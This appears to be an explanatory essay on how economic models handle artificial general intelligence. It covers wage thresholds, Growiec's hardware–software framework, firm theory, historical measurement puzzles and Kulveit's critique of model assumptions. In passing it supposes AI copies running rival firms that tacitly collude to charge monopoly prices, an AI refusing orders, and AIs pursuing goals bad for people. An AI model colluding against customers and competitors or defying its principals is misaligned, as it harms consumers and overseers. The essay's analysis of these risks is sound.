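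Wages can fall to the price of a machine before machines can do everything. *AGI Scenarios* describes a threshold of automation beyond which labour stops being scarce, even though some tasks still need people. Suppose production requires equal amounts of 100 tasks, and there are 100 workers and 300 machines, each able to do one unit of work. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, they can supply six units of each, but the workers can supply only two units of each of the other 50. Workers are therefore the bottleneck, and employers compete for them. If machines can do 90 tasks, 40 workers are enough to supply four units of each of the remaining ten. The other 60 workers do the same tasks as machines, and nobody will pay them more than a machine costs. Since any of them could take over one of the 40 jobs that machines can't do, those jobs pay no more either. The threshold in this example is 75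 tasks.

### Hardware and software instead of capital and labour

The Warsaw economist Jakub Growiec thinks inputs should be divided into hardware and software instead of capital and labour. *The Hardware-Software Model* (Growiec, 2019) proposed this division, and *Hardware and software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) developed it and applied it to American data. In a comment on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Growiec mentioned it as his own challenge to the distinction between capital and labour that Kulveit criticises.

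The framework starts from physics. Producing anything requires a physical action, which takes energy, and instructions for the action, which take information. Hardware is whatever performs the action, and software is whatever supplies the instructions. Output is

Y = F(X, S)

where X is hardware and S is software. If either is zero, so is output. People and machines can both supply each of them.

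| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Physical work, ζN | Machines, robots and computers, K |
| Software | Thinking work, AhN | Programs and AI, AψχK |

N is the number of workers, ζ is the physical work each of them does, and h is their average skill. K is physical capital, and χ is the fraction of it that consists of compute. A is the stock of technological knowledge, which people and programs both use, and ψ is the skill of the algorithms. Adding up each row gives

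Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

A person appears in both rows, as muscles and as a brain. So does a computer, because it uses energy to perform physical operations and also runs programs. A reader of *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec's summary for non-economists, remarked that software always has some physical form. But copying a program costs almost nothing, so the amount of digital software in use can grow as fast as the compute available to run it.

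A simple case shows how this changes the effect of building machines. Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of hardware and one of software. A hundred workers supply 100 units of software by thinking, and their muscles contribute nothing. In an economy with computers, half of the machines are computers, and each computer supplies two units of software.

| Machines | Computers among them | Software from people | Software from computers | Output |
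|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 400 |

Without computers, doubling the number of machines doesn't raise output, because people can't direct the extra ones. This is the ordinary capital–labour model, which Growiec and colleagues derive as a special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. With computers, doubling the number of machines doubles output. Software is then in surplus, so neither human thinking nor a better algorithm would add to output.

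The framework separates two changes that a capital–labour model treats as one. Mechanisation replaces muscles with machines, while automation replaces thinking with programs. During the Industrial Revolution, machines took over physical work and employers needed more people to do the thinking. Growiec and colleagues say it is false comfort to infer from this that new jobs will also appear when programs take over the thinking. They say machines replaced people in physical work long ago, as they replaced horses.

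It also limits how much technology can speed up growth, whereas in the AK model each improvement in technology makes growth faster, with no ceiling. Growiec and colleagues assume that technology improves only software, because physical work can vary in amount but not in quality. As software improves, output per machine approaches the most that the machine could produce with perfect instructions. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can add hardware, and it would speed up again only with a new kind of hardware.

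Income goes to whichever input is scarce. In an industrial economy, the scarce input was increasingly people who could think, and wages rose. Income shifts first to digital software as it replaces these people, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to shift towards the owners of compute once such software is plentiful. A capital–labour model cannot represent this shift if it counts AI programs and chips together as capital.

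Other predictions don't require the new framework. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that a capital–labour model also allows growth from accumulating machines alone, if machines can replace workers easily enough. The new framework adds a reason why replacing workers would become easier when machines learned to think. An economist using the capital–labour model could get similar growth by assuming that replacement is easier, but the model wouldn't explain why.

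Growiec and colleagues forecast that output will eventually grow as fast as compute, which they put at 20–30% a year. This figure is based on past decades rather than derived from the model. In those decades, computing was a small part of the economy and could expand partly by attracting more spending from elsewhere. It can no longer do so once it takes up most investment.

The American data give the forecast only limited support. Growiec and colleagues estimate that between 1968 and 2019 digital software grew by 4.8% a year, human thinking work and physical capital by 2.8%, and human physical work by 0.8%. Thinking work accounted for 42% of GDP growth and digital software for 28%. These estimates depend on a rough guess that people in manual jobs use mostly hardware and people in thinking jobs use mostly software. When the team allowed for changes in what each job involves, software's contribution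 rose to 47%. In both versions, software and human thinking were complements, so more of one made the other more valuable. The forecast requires them to become substitutes, which had not happened by 2019.

The framework also doesn't replace the old distinction between capital and labour for studying incomes. It explains what a brain or a chip contributes to production, but not who gets paid for it. A person can sell her chips and live on the proceeds, but she can't sell her brain, so economists still need to know what people own and what they can only hire out.

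### Where does one firm end and another begin?

Economists can treat AI as a quantity of compute in growth models without specifying how many separate AIs there are, but that number is harder to ignore in theories of firms and competition.

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if prices can coordinate people's work. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price and draw up a contract. A firm can tell an employee to do the job instead, but managing employees gets harder as their number grows. The firm therefore expands until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from somebody else.

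Suppose designing a label takes $40 worth of work. Buying the design adds $20 for searching and contracts, while having an employee do it adds $15 of a manager's time, so the firm does the job in-house. If AI cuts the cost of contracting to $1 and managing to $5, the firm will buy the design, but if managing falls to 10 cents instead, the firm will keep the job in-house. Coase's theory remains useful here, but it doesn't predict whether AI will make firms larger or smaller.

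In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) argue that economists would have to revise most later theories as well. Some explain firms as a way to keep trading partners from taking advantage of each other, a risk that may matter less when machines handle most transactions. Others stress the need to stop team members from shirking, which matters less if people do little of the work.

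Another theory is that firms are the best way to organise valuable knowledge, much of which nobody can put into words. Chatterji and colleagues retell the story of Matsushita, a Japanese company whose engineers were trying to build a home bread-making machine in 1985. X-rays of the dough didn't show them what a good baker did differently. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, spent months as an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and learned a particular way of stretching and twisting the dough. It took another year to get the machine to do it. If the baker had been an AI, the company could have copied its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, without anyone understanding the technique. A rival that obtained the weights could have done the same.

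Copying would also remove one reason for having layers of management. In many organisations, junior staff handle routine problems and pass only the hardest ones up, because the best expert has limited time. A firm that could run a thousand copies of its best expert wouldn't need to reserve her for the hardest problems.

It is then unclear how many agents a firm contains. Suppose one developer has three AI models, which run as a million copies and make decisions for 50 companies. There are three agents if we count models, a million if we count copies, and 50 if we count the companies they act for. Growiec and Prettner treat the copies as clones of a master program and think one AI might eventually dominate the others. But copies with different instructions and memories could compete with one another, as employees of rival companies do.

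Prices can depend on whether competing firms are run by copies of the same model. In a standard model of competition, each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. Suppose the price is $100 minus $1 for each unit sold, and each unit costs $10 to make. A monopolist charges $55, while nine independent firms charge $19. If copies of one model run all nine firms, each copy might infer that the others will reason exactly as it does. They could then all restrict their sales and charge $55 without exchanging a message, even though they would still be registered as nine competing companies.

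Forking and merging also make it harder to tell who owes a debt. If an AI that owes money splits into two, and one of the two then merges with a third AI, the lender needs to know which of them has to pay. Company law already deals with businesses that split and merge, and similar rules might work if AIs could own property. But companies do this rarely and document it, while AIs might do it thousands of times a day.

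Chatterji and colleagues go further and suggest that an AI able to plan the whole economy could make firms obsolete as units of analysis. They also think very capable AIs might still benefit from working in organisations, because computing how to divide scarce resources among agents who want different things is hard.

### Results that need a count of agents

Many standard results hold however economists count AIs, but others change or lose their meaning.

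| Result or statistic | Does it need a count of AIs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the AK model | No | It depends on saving and the productivity of machines |
| The ceiling on the woman's wage | No | It depends on the price of AI time and her relative output |
| Gains from trade | No | Two parties with different costs are enough |
| Income per person | Only if AIs count as persons | Each copy would add to the population |
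| The unemployment rate | Only if AIs count as workers | Each copy would add to the workforce |
| Prices with few sellers | Yes, if AIs set them | They depend on how many sellers decide independently |

A commenter on Byrnes's trilemma pointed out that in an economy with 100 times as many AIs as people, an unemployment rate of about 1% could mean that every human was out of work. Statisticians could avoid this by publishing a separate rate for people, since the number of people would still be clear.

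The problem is harder to fix for competition, because the number of companies doesn't show whether they decide independently. A regulator could check how the others set their prices when only one company's costs rise. If they change their prices by more than they have reason to, given that company's price and sales, the regulator has reason to suspect that there are fewer independent competitors than registered companies.

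## What happened when economists applied their concepts to very different economies?

Scholars doubted whether economic categories fit unfamiliar economies long before AI. In the 1890s, the German scholar Karl Bücher argued that ancient Greece had run on household management and followed different economic principles from modern capitalism. Eduard Meyer replied that capitalist firms in Athens had produced for foreign markets much as modern ones do. According to The Memory Bank's *A short history of economic anthropology*, Max Weber settled the matter by observing that ancient Greece had to be different to interest anyone, but also in some sense the same for anyone to understand it.

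Better evidence has since come from the islands of Melanesia, the Soviet Union and the history of lighting.

### Polanyi's two meanings of "economic"

The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought such arguments were confused because the word "economic" has two unrelated meanings, which he called formal and substantive. *The formal and substantive definitions* (Polanyi, 2013) is a passage reprinted from a book published in 1977, after his death.

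The formal meaning of "economic" is about making the best of limited means. A general with too few troops economises in this sense, and so does a chess player who is short of time. It applies to anything that can reason, and Polanyi includes angels and devils. The substantive meaning is about how people get a living from nature and from one another. Every society has a settled way of supplying the material things people use to satisfy their wants. The wants can be spiritual. Building a temple, for example, is part of the economy because it takes stone.

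In a market society, the two meanings coincide. Most families live by selling their work and buying what they need, so to provide for themselves they must choose well at given prices. Polanyi accepts that a single concept is reasonable there, but he calls treating every human economy as a market the "economistic fallacy". On his view, price theory can explain how people get their living only where they get it through markets. Elsewhere, family ties, religion or political duty may determine who gives what to whom.

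### Kula exchange

The standard example comes from Bronislaw Malinowski's *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922), about the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. Trobriand men sailed long distances to exchange shell ornaments with lifelong partners on other islands, a practice called kula. Red shell necklaces travelled clockwise around a ring of islands, and white shell armbands travelled anticlockwise. A man who received a necklace owed his partner an armband of similar worth, perhaps a year later, and he decided for himself what was good enough. He could keep a famous piece for a while and enjoy the prestige, but then he had to pass it on.

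Haggling over kula ornaments was shameful, but on the same voyages men also bartered everyday goods and haggled freely. They called this barter *gimwali*, and would complain that someone with bad manners did his kula as if it were *gimwali*.

Malinowski believed that the Trobrianders disproved the idea that "economic man" is universal, because they ran a complicated trade between islands based on generosity, without money or a state. But The Memory Bank points out that everything he recorded is consistent with people maximising their own utility. Suppose a man has one fine necklace and three partners on the next island. The necklace has no price, but he still faces a choice under scarcity, because he can give it to only one partner and will gain most prestige if he chooses the one who is likely to send back the best armband.

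In the 1960s, this reply became the position of a school of anthropologists, the formalists. According to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *The Anthropology of Both/And*, they held that economic rationality is universal among humans and that the methods of modern economics explain it best. Behaviour that looked irrational to European visitors might have an ordinary explanation. People who don't save for next year, for example, may have nowhere to store the food. The substantivists, who followed Polanyi, answered that different cultures organise production and consumption by different logics.

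The formalists were right that Trobrianders make choices, but that alone doesn't predict what they will choose. If the man gives away his necklace, he must value prestige more, and if he keeps it, he must value the necklace more. The theory fits either way, which is the same defect that Stigler and Becker saw in explanations based on changing tastes. To predict anything, an economist first has to know which way necklaces travel, who a man's partners are and that he may not haggle, which she can learn only from someone like Malinowski. In a market, a glut of necklaces would lower their price in armbands, but the rules of kula forbid the bidding that would bring the price down.

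Economic categories fit the Trobriand Islands even less well. After each harvest, a man gave a large part of his yams to his sister's household. An economist compiling national accounts would have to call this a tax, a gift or a kind of rent. Her choice would change every household's recorded income without changing how many yams people ate.

*Economic Anthropology After the Great Debate* describes the dispute between the two schools as unresolved at the end of the 1960s, and few anthropologists now identify with either side. The schools were partly answering different questions. Polanyi had already accepted that the logic of means and ends applies to everyone, and the formalists couldn't use that logic to work out what a society's institutions would be.

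Polanyi's history has held up less well than his distinction. *Polanyi Critique* notes that much of the later criticism concerned his claim that markets were marginal before the nineteenth century, since other scholars have found that prices already mattered a good deal. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss had argued in 1924 that all societies have money and markets, and that only impersonal ones are peculiar to capitalism. Trobriand barter supports Mauss, since price theory could explain how many yams a man got for a pot, even if it couldn't explain what he got for a necklace.

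### One economy with two growth rates

The Soviet Union of the 1930s looked more familiar to economists because it had factories, wages and money. But the state told firms what to produce and set many of the prices. The American economist Abram Bergson spent years estimating how fast this economy had grown.

Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, gives two of Bergson's estimates of Soviet growth from 1928 to 1937. National output in 1937 was 2.75 times its 1928 level (growth of 11.9% a year) if goods are valued at their 1928 cost, but only 1.62 times (5.5% a year) if they are valued at their 1937 cost. Ofer, in *Index Number Relativity*, uses another of Bergson's tables and finds almost the same gap, with estimates of 2.65 and 1.54.

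For example, suppose an economy produces only grain and machines. A tonne of grain always costs 1 rouble, while mass production cuts the price of a machine from 10 roubles to 2.

| | 1928 | 1937 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of grain | 100 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| Machines | 10 | 50 | 5 times |
| Value of output at 1928 prices | 200 | 610 | 3.05 times |
| Value of output at 1937 prices | 120 | 210 | 1.75 times |

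Production of machines has grown fastest, and machines have also become much cheaper. Total output therefore appears to grow much faster when it is valued at early prices, which give machines a large weight, than at late prices. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who discovered it in estimates of Soviet manufacturing.

The Soviet figures follow the same pattern. Tractors and motor vehicles rose from 1% of the value of machinery output in 1928 to 37% in 1937, while their prices fell by more than half. Richard Moorsteen found that Soviet machinery output had risen 18-fold by 1937 at 1928 prices, 9-fold at 1937 prices and 5.5-fold at 1955 prices.

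None of these figures is a mistake. A machine counts for more at early prices because people had to give up much more grain to get one in 1928 than in 1937. The choice of prices affects measures of the economy's structure as well as its growth. *Russian National Income, 1885–1913* (1983) puts investment in 1928 at 25% of national output in early prices but at only 13–14% in late ones. Historians studying how much more Stalin's planners made people save therefore have two very different starting points.

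One common solution is to take the geometric average of the two estimates, which gives growth of about 8.7% a year for Bergson's figures. Another is to change the weights every year, as modern statisticians do. Ofer says this usually gives a result close to the average, though it makes the index path dependent.

The effect then almost disappeared. Bergson estimated growth from 1928 to 1955 at 3.50-fold using 1937 costs and 3.35-fold using 1950 costs. Ofer explains that the Soviet economy had completed most of its structural change before the Second World War. An index of total output can therefore work quite well even in a planned economy, as long as relative prices don't change much.

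A deeper problem was that economists couldn't assume Soviet prices carried the same information as market prices. In a market, a high price is evidence that something is scarce, but a high price set by an official may not be. Bergson tried to correct for this by removing sales taxes and adding a charge for the use of capital. Rosefielde (2003), in *Tea Leaves and Productivity*, objects that such corrections can't turn official prices into measures of what a factory could have made instead.

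### How Soviet managers met their targets

The Soviet government's own figures showed even faster growth, 16.7% a year between 1928 and 1937. Officials measured output in the fixed prices of 1926/27 so that factories couldn't meet their targets by raising prices. But a new product had no 1926/27 price, so it usually entered the plan at the cost of its first small production run, when each unit was expensive to make.

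Suppose a factory has to produce goods worth 10,000 roubles. An old pump costs 40 roubles to make and has a plan price of 40. A new pump has a plan price of 100, but after a year of mass production it also costs 40 to make. The manager can meet the target by making 250 old pumps for 10,000 roubles or 100 new ones for 4,000. If he chooses the new ones, recorded output will be the same as before, with much less work.

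Harrison explains this with the ordinary economics of choice. Planners wanted managers to work harder, managers wanted to meet the plan with less effort, and the planners couldn't check everything. In 1934, officials in Moscow approved more than 39,000 plan prices. When the planners asked factories to adjust the prices of new products for inflation, managers chose whatever adjustment made their output look largest.

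The Soviet archives, opened after the country collapsed, confirmed that the system had worked this way, though they didn't show how much it had inflated the figures. They could have contradicted Harrison's account, for example by showing that the central statisticians had invented the numbers. The Soviet case is therefore stronger evidence for the economics of choice than kula, where any behaviour would have fitted the theory. But new products may not explain the whole gap between the official figures and Bergson's, since Rosefielde notes that another economist's recalculation left part of it unexplained.

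The same pricing rule could also make growth look too slow. When weapons factories switched to mass production, the prices of existing weapons fell by more than half between 1941 and 1943. The index then counted new weapons at low wartime prices but still counted older ones at high peacetime prices. By 1944, the official index of defence production was 3.1 times its 1940 level, while independent estimates put it at 3.9 times.

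Western statisticians tend to give new products too little weight, because they add them to the index late and miss much of the improvement over earlier products. Soviet statisticians gave new goods too much weight, but the economist Peter Wiles suggested that this might accidentally have produced the more accurate picture. Warren Nutter, who made his own estimates of Soviet output, compared the problem to measuring a caterpillar's growth as it becomes a butterfly.

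### The price of light

In the 1990s, the American economist William Nordhaus tried to avoid this problem by measuring what people use a product for. Candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs are hard to compare as objects, but they all produce light, which can be measured in lumens.

According to BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Nordhaus burned 9 kg of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded its glow with a light meter. Then he bought a Roman lamp, filled it with sesame oil and measured that. An eggcup of oil burned all day and gave a steadier, brighter light. By combining such measurements with historical prices and wages, he could calculate what an hour of light had cost people throughout history.

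| Source of light | How long 60 hours of work would keep a bright bulb's worth of light burning |
|---|---|
| Wood fire in prehistory | 54 minutes |
| Carbon-filament bulb in 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb in 1920 | More than 5 months |
| Electric bulb in 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb a few years later | 52 years |

Conventional price indexes missed most of this. They can follow the price of candles, then kerosene, then electricity, but they don't record how much more light people get for their money at each switch. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) report in their *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* that the dollar price of light in 1992 was about a three-hundredth of its level in 1800. According to City AM's *A ray of light in these dark days*, Nordhaus found that a conventional index would have risen 900 to 1,600 times more than the true price. The lower figure corresponds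 to an error of about 3.6% a year for 192 years.

An error that large in the price of light has little effect on real wages by itself. If people always spent 1% of their budget on light, a thousandfold error in its price would change the growth of their real wages by only about 7% over the whole period. Nordhaus asked what would follow if official figures were also wrong about other goods. He sorted goods into three groups, from those that had hardly changed, such as food cooked at home, to those that technology had transformed, such as transport and medicine. He then guessed how large the error was in each group.

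Official data show American real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus's cautious guesses put the rise at 40-fold, and his bolder ones at 190-fold. The overall errors behind his figures are only about 0.6% and 1.4% a year, but they compound over nearly two centuries.

The economist Charles Hulten tested the results by working backwards from disposable income per person in 1991, which was about $17,200. If income had grown 13-fold since 1800, the average person then would have had $1,300 a year in 1991 dollars. Growth of 40-fold implies $430, and growth of 190-fold implies $90. In 1991, $90 wouldn't have paid for a year's food, yet people in 1800 managed to live. Bresnahan and Gordon conclude that the figures strain belief.

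One reason is that people may care less and less about each extra lumen. Another is that they come to need things their ancestors didn't miss. A family in a modern suburb needs a car because shops and jobs are miles away. Their great-grandparents walked to the shops and met their neighbours on the way. The amount the modern family would pay to keep its car therefore exaggerates how much the car improved people's lives. Bresnahan and Gordon think it is "surely an analytical error" to assume that tastes stay fixed for decades or centuries.

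They also describe a thought experiment in which you choose between spending $1,000 from the American retailer Sears's 1893 catalogue, at 1893 prices, and spending it from the 1993 one. Most people would like to use both, spending the first few hundred dollars at the old prices, on things like steak at 50 cents a pound and work trousers at $2.29, and the rest on video recorders and other inventions. So how much an 1893 dollar is worth today depends on how many dollars a person has and what they already own.

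### Which concepts travelled well

The Soviet case is the best evidence that reasoning about choices and constraints applies to very different economies better than aggregates and institutional categories do. That reasoning explained how managers behaved in an economy with few free markets. But the estimated growth rate halved when economists changed the weights, and prices were no longer a reliable guide to scarcity. Slave economies fit the same pattern, because an owner's calculations are easy to follow but GDP depends on whether workers are legally property.

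The other evidence is less clear. Economists could predict almost nothing about kula exchange by reasoning about choice until an anthropologist had described its rules. Aggregates worked well enough for the Soviet Union once the structure of its economy had stabilized. The concept of a market applied to more of the past than Polanyi believed. The lumen, a unit from physics, applied most widely of all these concepts, but attempts to turn cheap light into a measure of living standards had problems because people's wants had changed.

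In these cases, economic concepts seem to have worked where the conditions behind them still held. Economists could use prices to identify what was scarce when buyers and sellers could bid. Growth rates were fairly definite when relative prices were steady. The price of light could be meaningfully compared across thousands of years because people have always wanted to see after dark. These cases don't show how often concepts fail in general, since they are famous partly because they caused trouble.

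A post-AGI economy differs from all of these cases because nobody can yet observe it. Malinowski lived with the Trobrianders, historians could eventually read the Soviet archives, and Nordhaus could buy a Roman lamp and light it, so each could find out that an idea was wrong. Economists who write about AGI must choose their concepts before they have such evidence.

Forecasters of a post-AGI economy have only today's prices. Soviet growth looked faster when measured in early prices than in later ones, and forecasts in today's prices will likewise be too high if AI makes the fastest-growing goods much cheaper. Forecasts also leave out goods that don't exist yet, because those goods have no price today, and this biases them downward. In theory, a statistician should value a missing good at the lowest price at which nobody would buy it, but economists couldn't observe that price even for Soviet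 goods that appeared a few years later.

Finally, all three cases involved only humans. Harrison could explain what Soviet managers did partly because he could assume that they preferred less effort to more. An AI running a factory might not have that preference, and an economist would have to learn its preferences before predicting how it would respond to a target.

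## Should economists adapt existing models or build from first principles?

Until somebody can observe a post-AGI economy, economists can check whether a model's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but they have little way to check the assumptions. Kulveit argues in a February 2026 essay that nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing those assumptions. A model reduces a world with more detail than anyone could write down to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. He calls this a projection. Solving the equations is comparatively easy, and economists usually do it correctly. Choosing which numbers to include is harder, because whatever the economist leaves out can't affect the answer. For example, a model that represents AI only as a quantity of capital can't show what happens when an AI refuses an order.

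Economists chose their usual projections to suit human economies, and Kulveit thinks these may fail systematically once AIs can want things, own things or copy themselves. He also suspects that economists often start with an intuition, then search an enormous range of possible models for one that agrees with it. The conclusion may still be true, but an economist with a different intuition could have found equally respectable equations for the opposite conclusion. If AGI makes the intuition wrong, correct algebra won't make the conclusion reliable.

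Kulveit sees two sound ways to proceed. The first is to broaden the analysis and ask what each assumption depends on. Someone who assumes secure property, for example, has to ask who will govern, then who will have the weapons, and ends up with probabilities for many outcomes. Kulveit thinks anyone who wants to forecast or recommend policy has to do this. The second is to model one mechanism and say clearly where the model stops applying, much as Polanyi limited price theory to people who make their living through markets.

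Kulveit objects to narrow work that people present as broad. Few economists claim in a paper to have considered everything important, but summaries and tweets reach more people than the paper and leave out its conditions. When a critic attacks the broad claim, its defenders can respond by defending only the mathematics, which nobody disputes.

One of his two examples is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu forecast modest gains. The central calculation multiplies the share of work that AI can profitably do by the saving on that work. For instance, if AI does 5% of the economy's work and saves 15% of the cost, productivity rises by 0.75%. The forecast depends almost entirely on how the share of work is estimated. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that low estimates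 of this kind consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4. Acemoglu's paper is now mainly of historical interest as an estimate of what the AI of its time might do.

Kulveit's other example is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality. He thinks it takes too much for granted about who will control the machines, though he can't accuse it of underrating AI, because it assumes full automation. He gives its central assumptions about a one in a hundred chance of coming true, compared with one in a thousand for Acemoglu's.

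### Ten assumptions at 60%

Kulveit shows how such low figures can arise with a short calculation. In the example, an economist ignores ten questions, any of which could reverse the conclusion, and in effect assumes the likelier answer to each. If each assumption has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the ten assumptions are independent, and many of them aren't. Whether courts protect shareholders, whether governments can collect taxes and whether companies obey their owners all depend partly on whether people keep control of AI. Suppose there is an even chance that people keep control, and that each assumption is 90% likely to hold if they do and 30% likely if they don't. Each is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 17%.

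Assumptions can also conflict. Kulveit mentions economists who expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable and also treat AI as capital that firms can copy at will. But copying AI removes most of the protection that comparative advantage gives human workers. Even if three assumptions are each 60% likely, it may be impossible for all three to be true together, and an analysis that needs all of them would then be certain to fail.

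The calculation also requires that a single wrong assumption ruins the result. If a conclusion needs only three of the ten assumptions, the chance that all three hold is 22%. And if each error reversed a yes-or-no answer, a second error would reverse it back. The chance of an even number of errors among ten is almost one half, so the answer would be right far more often than 0.6% of the time, but no better than guessing. Kulveit's figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often economic models are wrong, though it is a good argument for listing assumptions.

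### Which conclusions would fail?

The best reply to Kulveit came from a reader who agreed that the choice of assumptions matters most, and asked which published conclusion would be false if some AIs were consumers or if AI changed what people want. The reader thought that two of the most prominent predictions, explosive growth in output and a shrinking labour share, would hold in both cases.

The reader is right about AI consumers, since neither prediction depends on whether people or AIs use the output. Changing preferences threaten the predictions slightly more. An AI that persuaded people to save less would slow growth, and one that gave them a taste for human company would raise the labour share. But Kulveit gives no reason to expect preferences to change in those particular directions.

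Kulveit answered by pointing to Acemoglu's paper and to Trammell and Patel's essay. He preferred not to dissect them himself, since an AI could do that, and linked to critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. He endorsed six of its points about the essay. The reader thought these amounted to two concerns, that AIs might have goals that are bad for people and that law, markets or democracy might break down. The reader agreed that Trammell and Patel should have said they were assuming neither would happen, but thought a short disclaimer would be enough and nobody needed to list ten assumptions.

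Kulveit replied that such a disclaimer leaves out whom the AIs serve, which is much of what people disagree about in a debate about distribution. His example was the AI-run scientific foundation, whose income reaches no human but whose wealth Trammell and Patel's accounting would still treat as human. He conceded that many of the problems he raised go away if "aligned" means that all AIs taken together serve the good of humanity as a whole. In that case, he added, the inequality Trammell and Patel worry about would probably go away too.

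Kulveit called most economic modelling of the post-AGI world "irrelevant or actively misleading". After this exchange, that claim is hard to defend for predictions about total output, but it is a fair warning about predictions of who will benefit.

Kulveit calls Korinek the central example of an economist who doesn't make these mistakes. Another online critic disagrees. Wages collapse in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios for the transition to AGI, and the critic complains that they never ask whether a society could hold together with wages below what people need to live.

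### Putting AGI into familiar models

Economists who want to keep the standard models can reply that these models already give extreme results when taken literally. Cunningham shows this in *Taking AGI Literally* with an ordinary Cobb–Douglas economy in which labour earns two thirds of income. He treats AGIs as extra workers, starts with 100 million of them, and doubles their number every year. If the effective workforce doubles while capital stays the same, output is multiplied by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59%. (Cunningham gives a third in his draft, which is too low for this labour share.) Some of the extra output becomes new capital, so output is soon doubling every year as well.

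Slow adoption would delay this less than one might expect. Suppose potential output doubles every year, while actual output closes 3.4% of the gap each year, a pace that would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap.

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.13 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.37 | 21% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.87 | 36% |
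| 5 | 32 | 2.89 | 55% |

If Cunningham is right, growth forecasts are modest because economists leave AGI out of standard models, not because the models can't represent it. He cites a survey in which experts expected only about 1.5% of extra growth from a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. His argument is a good answer to the objection that standard models predict too little growth from AGI. It doesn't answer Kulveit's other questions, because the AGIs in Cunningham's example work but don't own or want anything.

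The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of economists, has organised a larger effort of this kind. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked the authors who met at Stanford in September 2025 to "suspend disbelief", assume that something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists, and work out what it would mean for their own field. The "country of geniuses" phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and refers to millions of systems that at least match the brightest people in nearly every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster.

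Some of the sixteen chapters question ideas that economists have long relied on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI could collect so much of the knowledge now scattered among individuals that central planning would outperform markets, which would overturn Friedrich Hayek's best-known argument for markets. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model an AI that passes on information so efficiently that people have too little reason to produce any. Other chapters apply familiar tools on a larger scale. Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much humanity should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, and his baseline estimate is about 16% of GDP a year.

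Each author narrows the view, in Kulveit's sense, by starting from a stated premise and staying within one field. Agrawal and colleagues connect the chapters, but nobody had to make the chapters' assumptions consistent. Korinek and Lockwood's chapter depends on a government strong enough to tax an AI that owns the economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that power could pass to whoever controls the AI that does the planning. If that happened, it isn't clear that a government could still collect the tax.

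The wider research programme extends well beyond growth theory. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges". Growth, innovation and income distribution are familiar subjects for economists. The other six are international economic relations, the flow of information, AI safety, human well-being, the transition from today's economy to the new one, and who holds decision-making power. The paper doesn't list whether AIs can be owners or consumers as a separate challenge, but economists could hardly study distribution, power and well-being after AGI without deciding this.

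### Eight assumptions under strain

Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, also wants to revise economics rather than replace it. In a March 2026 lecture, published in the Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), he reviewed eight standard assumptions and argued that AI is a shock to information as well as to production. Economists infer things they can't observe from things they can, and AI makes many of those inferences less reliable. For example, a good essay used to be evidence that a student had learned something, but a student with a chatbot can now hand one in without learning anything.

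| Field | Usual assumption | What Leigh expects to become scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology raises productivity across the board | Tasks that resist automation |
| Wages | Education is a good measure of scarce thinking skills | Judgement under uncertainty |
| Education | Doing something well shows that a person knows how | Credible measures of ability |
| Contracts | Incentives keep delegates in line | Clearly specified goals |
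| Expertise | Information and judgement come together | People who will take responsibility |
| Welfare | Choices reveal what people already wanted | Reliable evidence about welfare |
| Innovation | Valuable ideas are hard to find | The ability to choose among ideas |
| Trade | Countries' exports reflect their own workers and resources | Institutions that combine human and machine thinking well |

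Leigh is confident that economics will adapt, because economic frameworks "rarely collapse". But most of the eight subjects he lists suit the next few years better than a world with AGI. Judgement and the ability to choose among ideas stay scarce only while machines are worse at them than people, and an AI that could do essentially all valuable work would be good at both. Responsibility might stay scarce for longer, because courts could keep requiring a human signature on an audit or a treatment plan. That would depend on the law, but Leigh's subjects include neither property nor government.

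### Scenarios instead of forecasts

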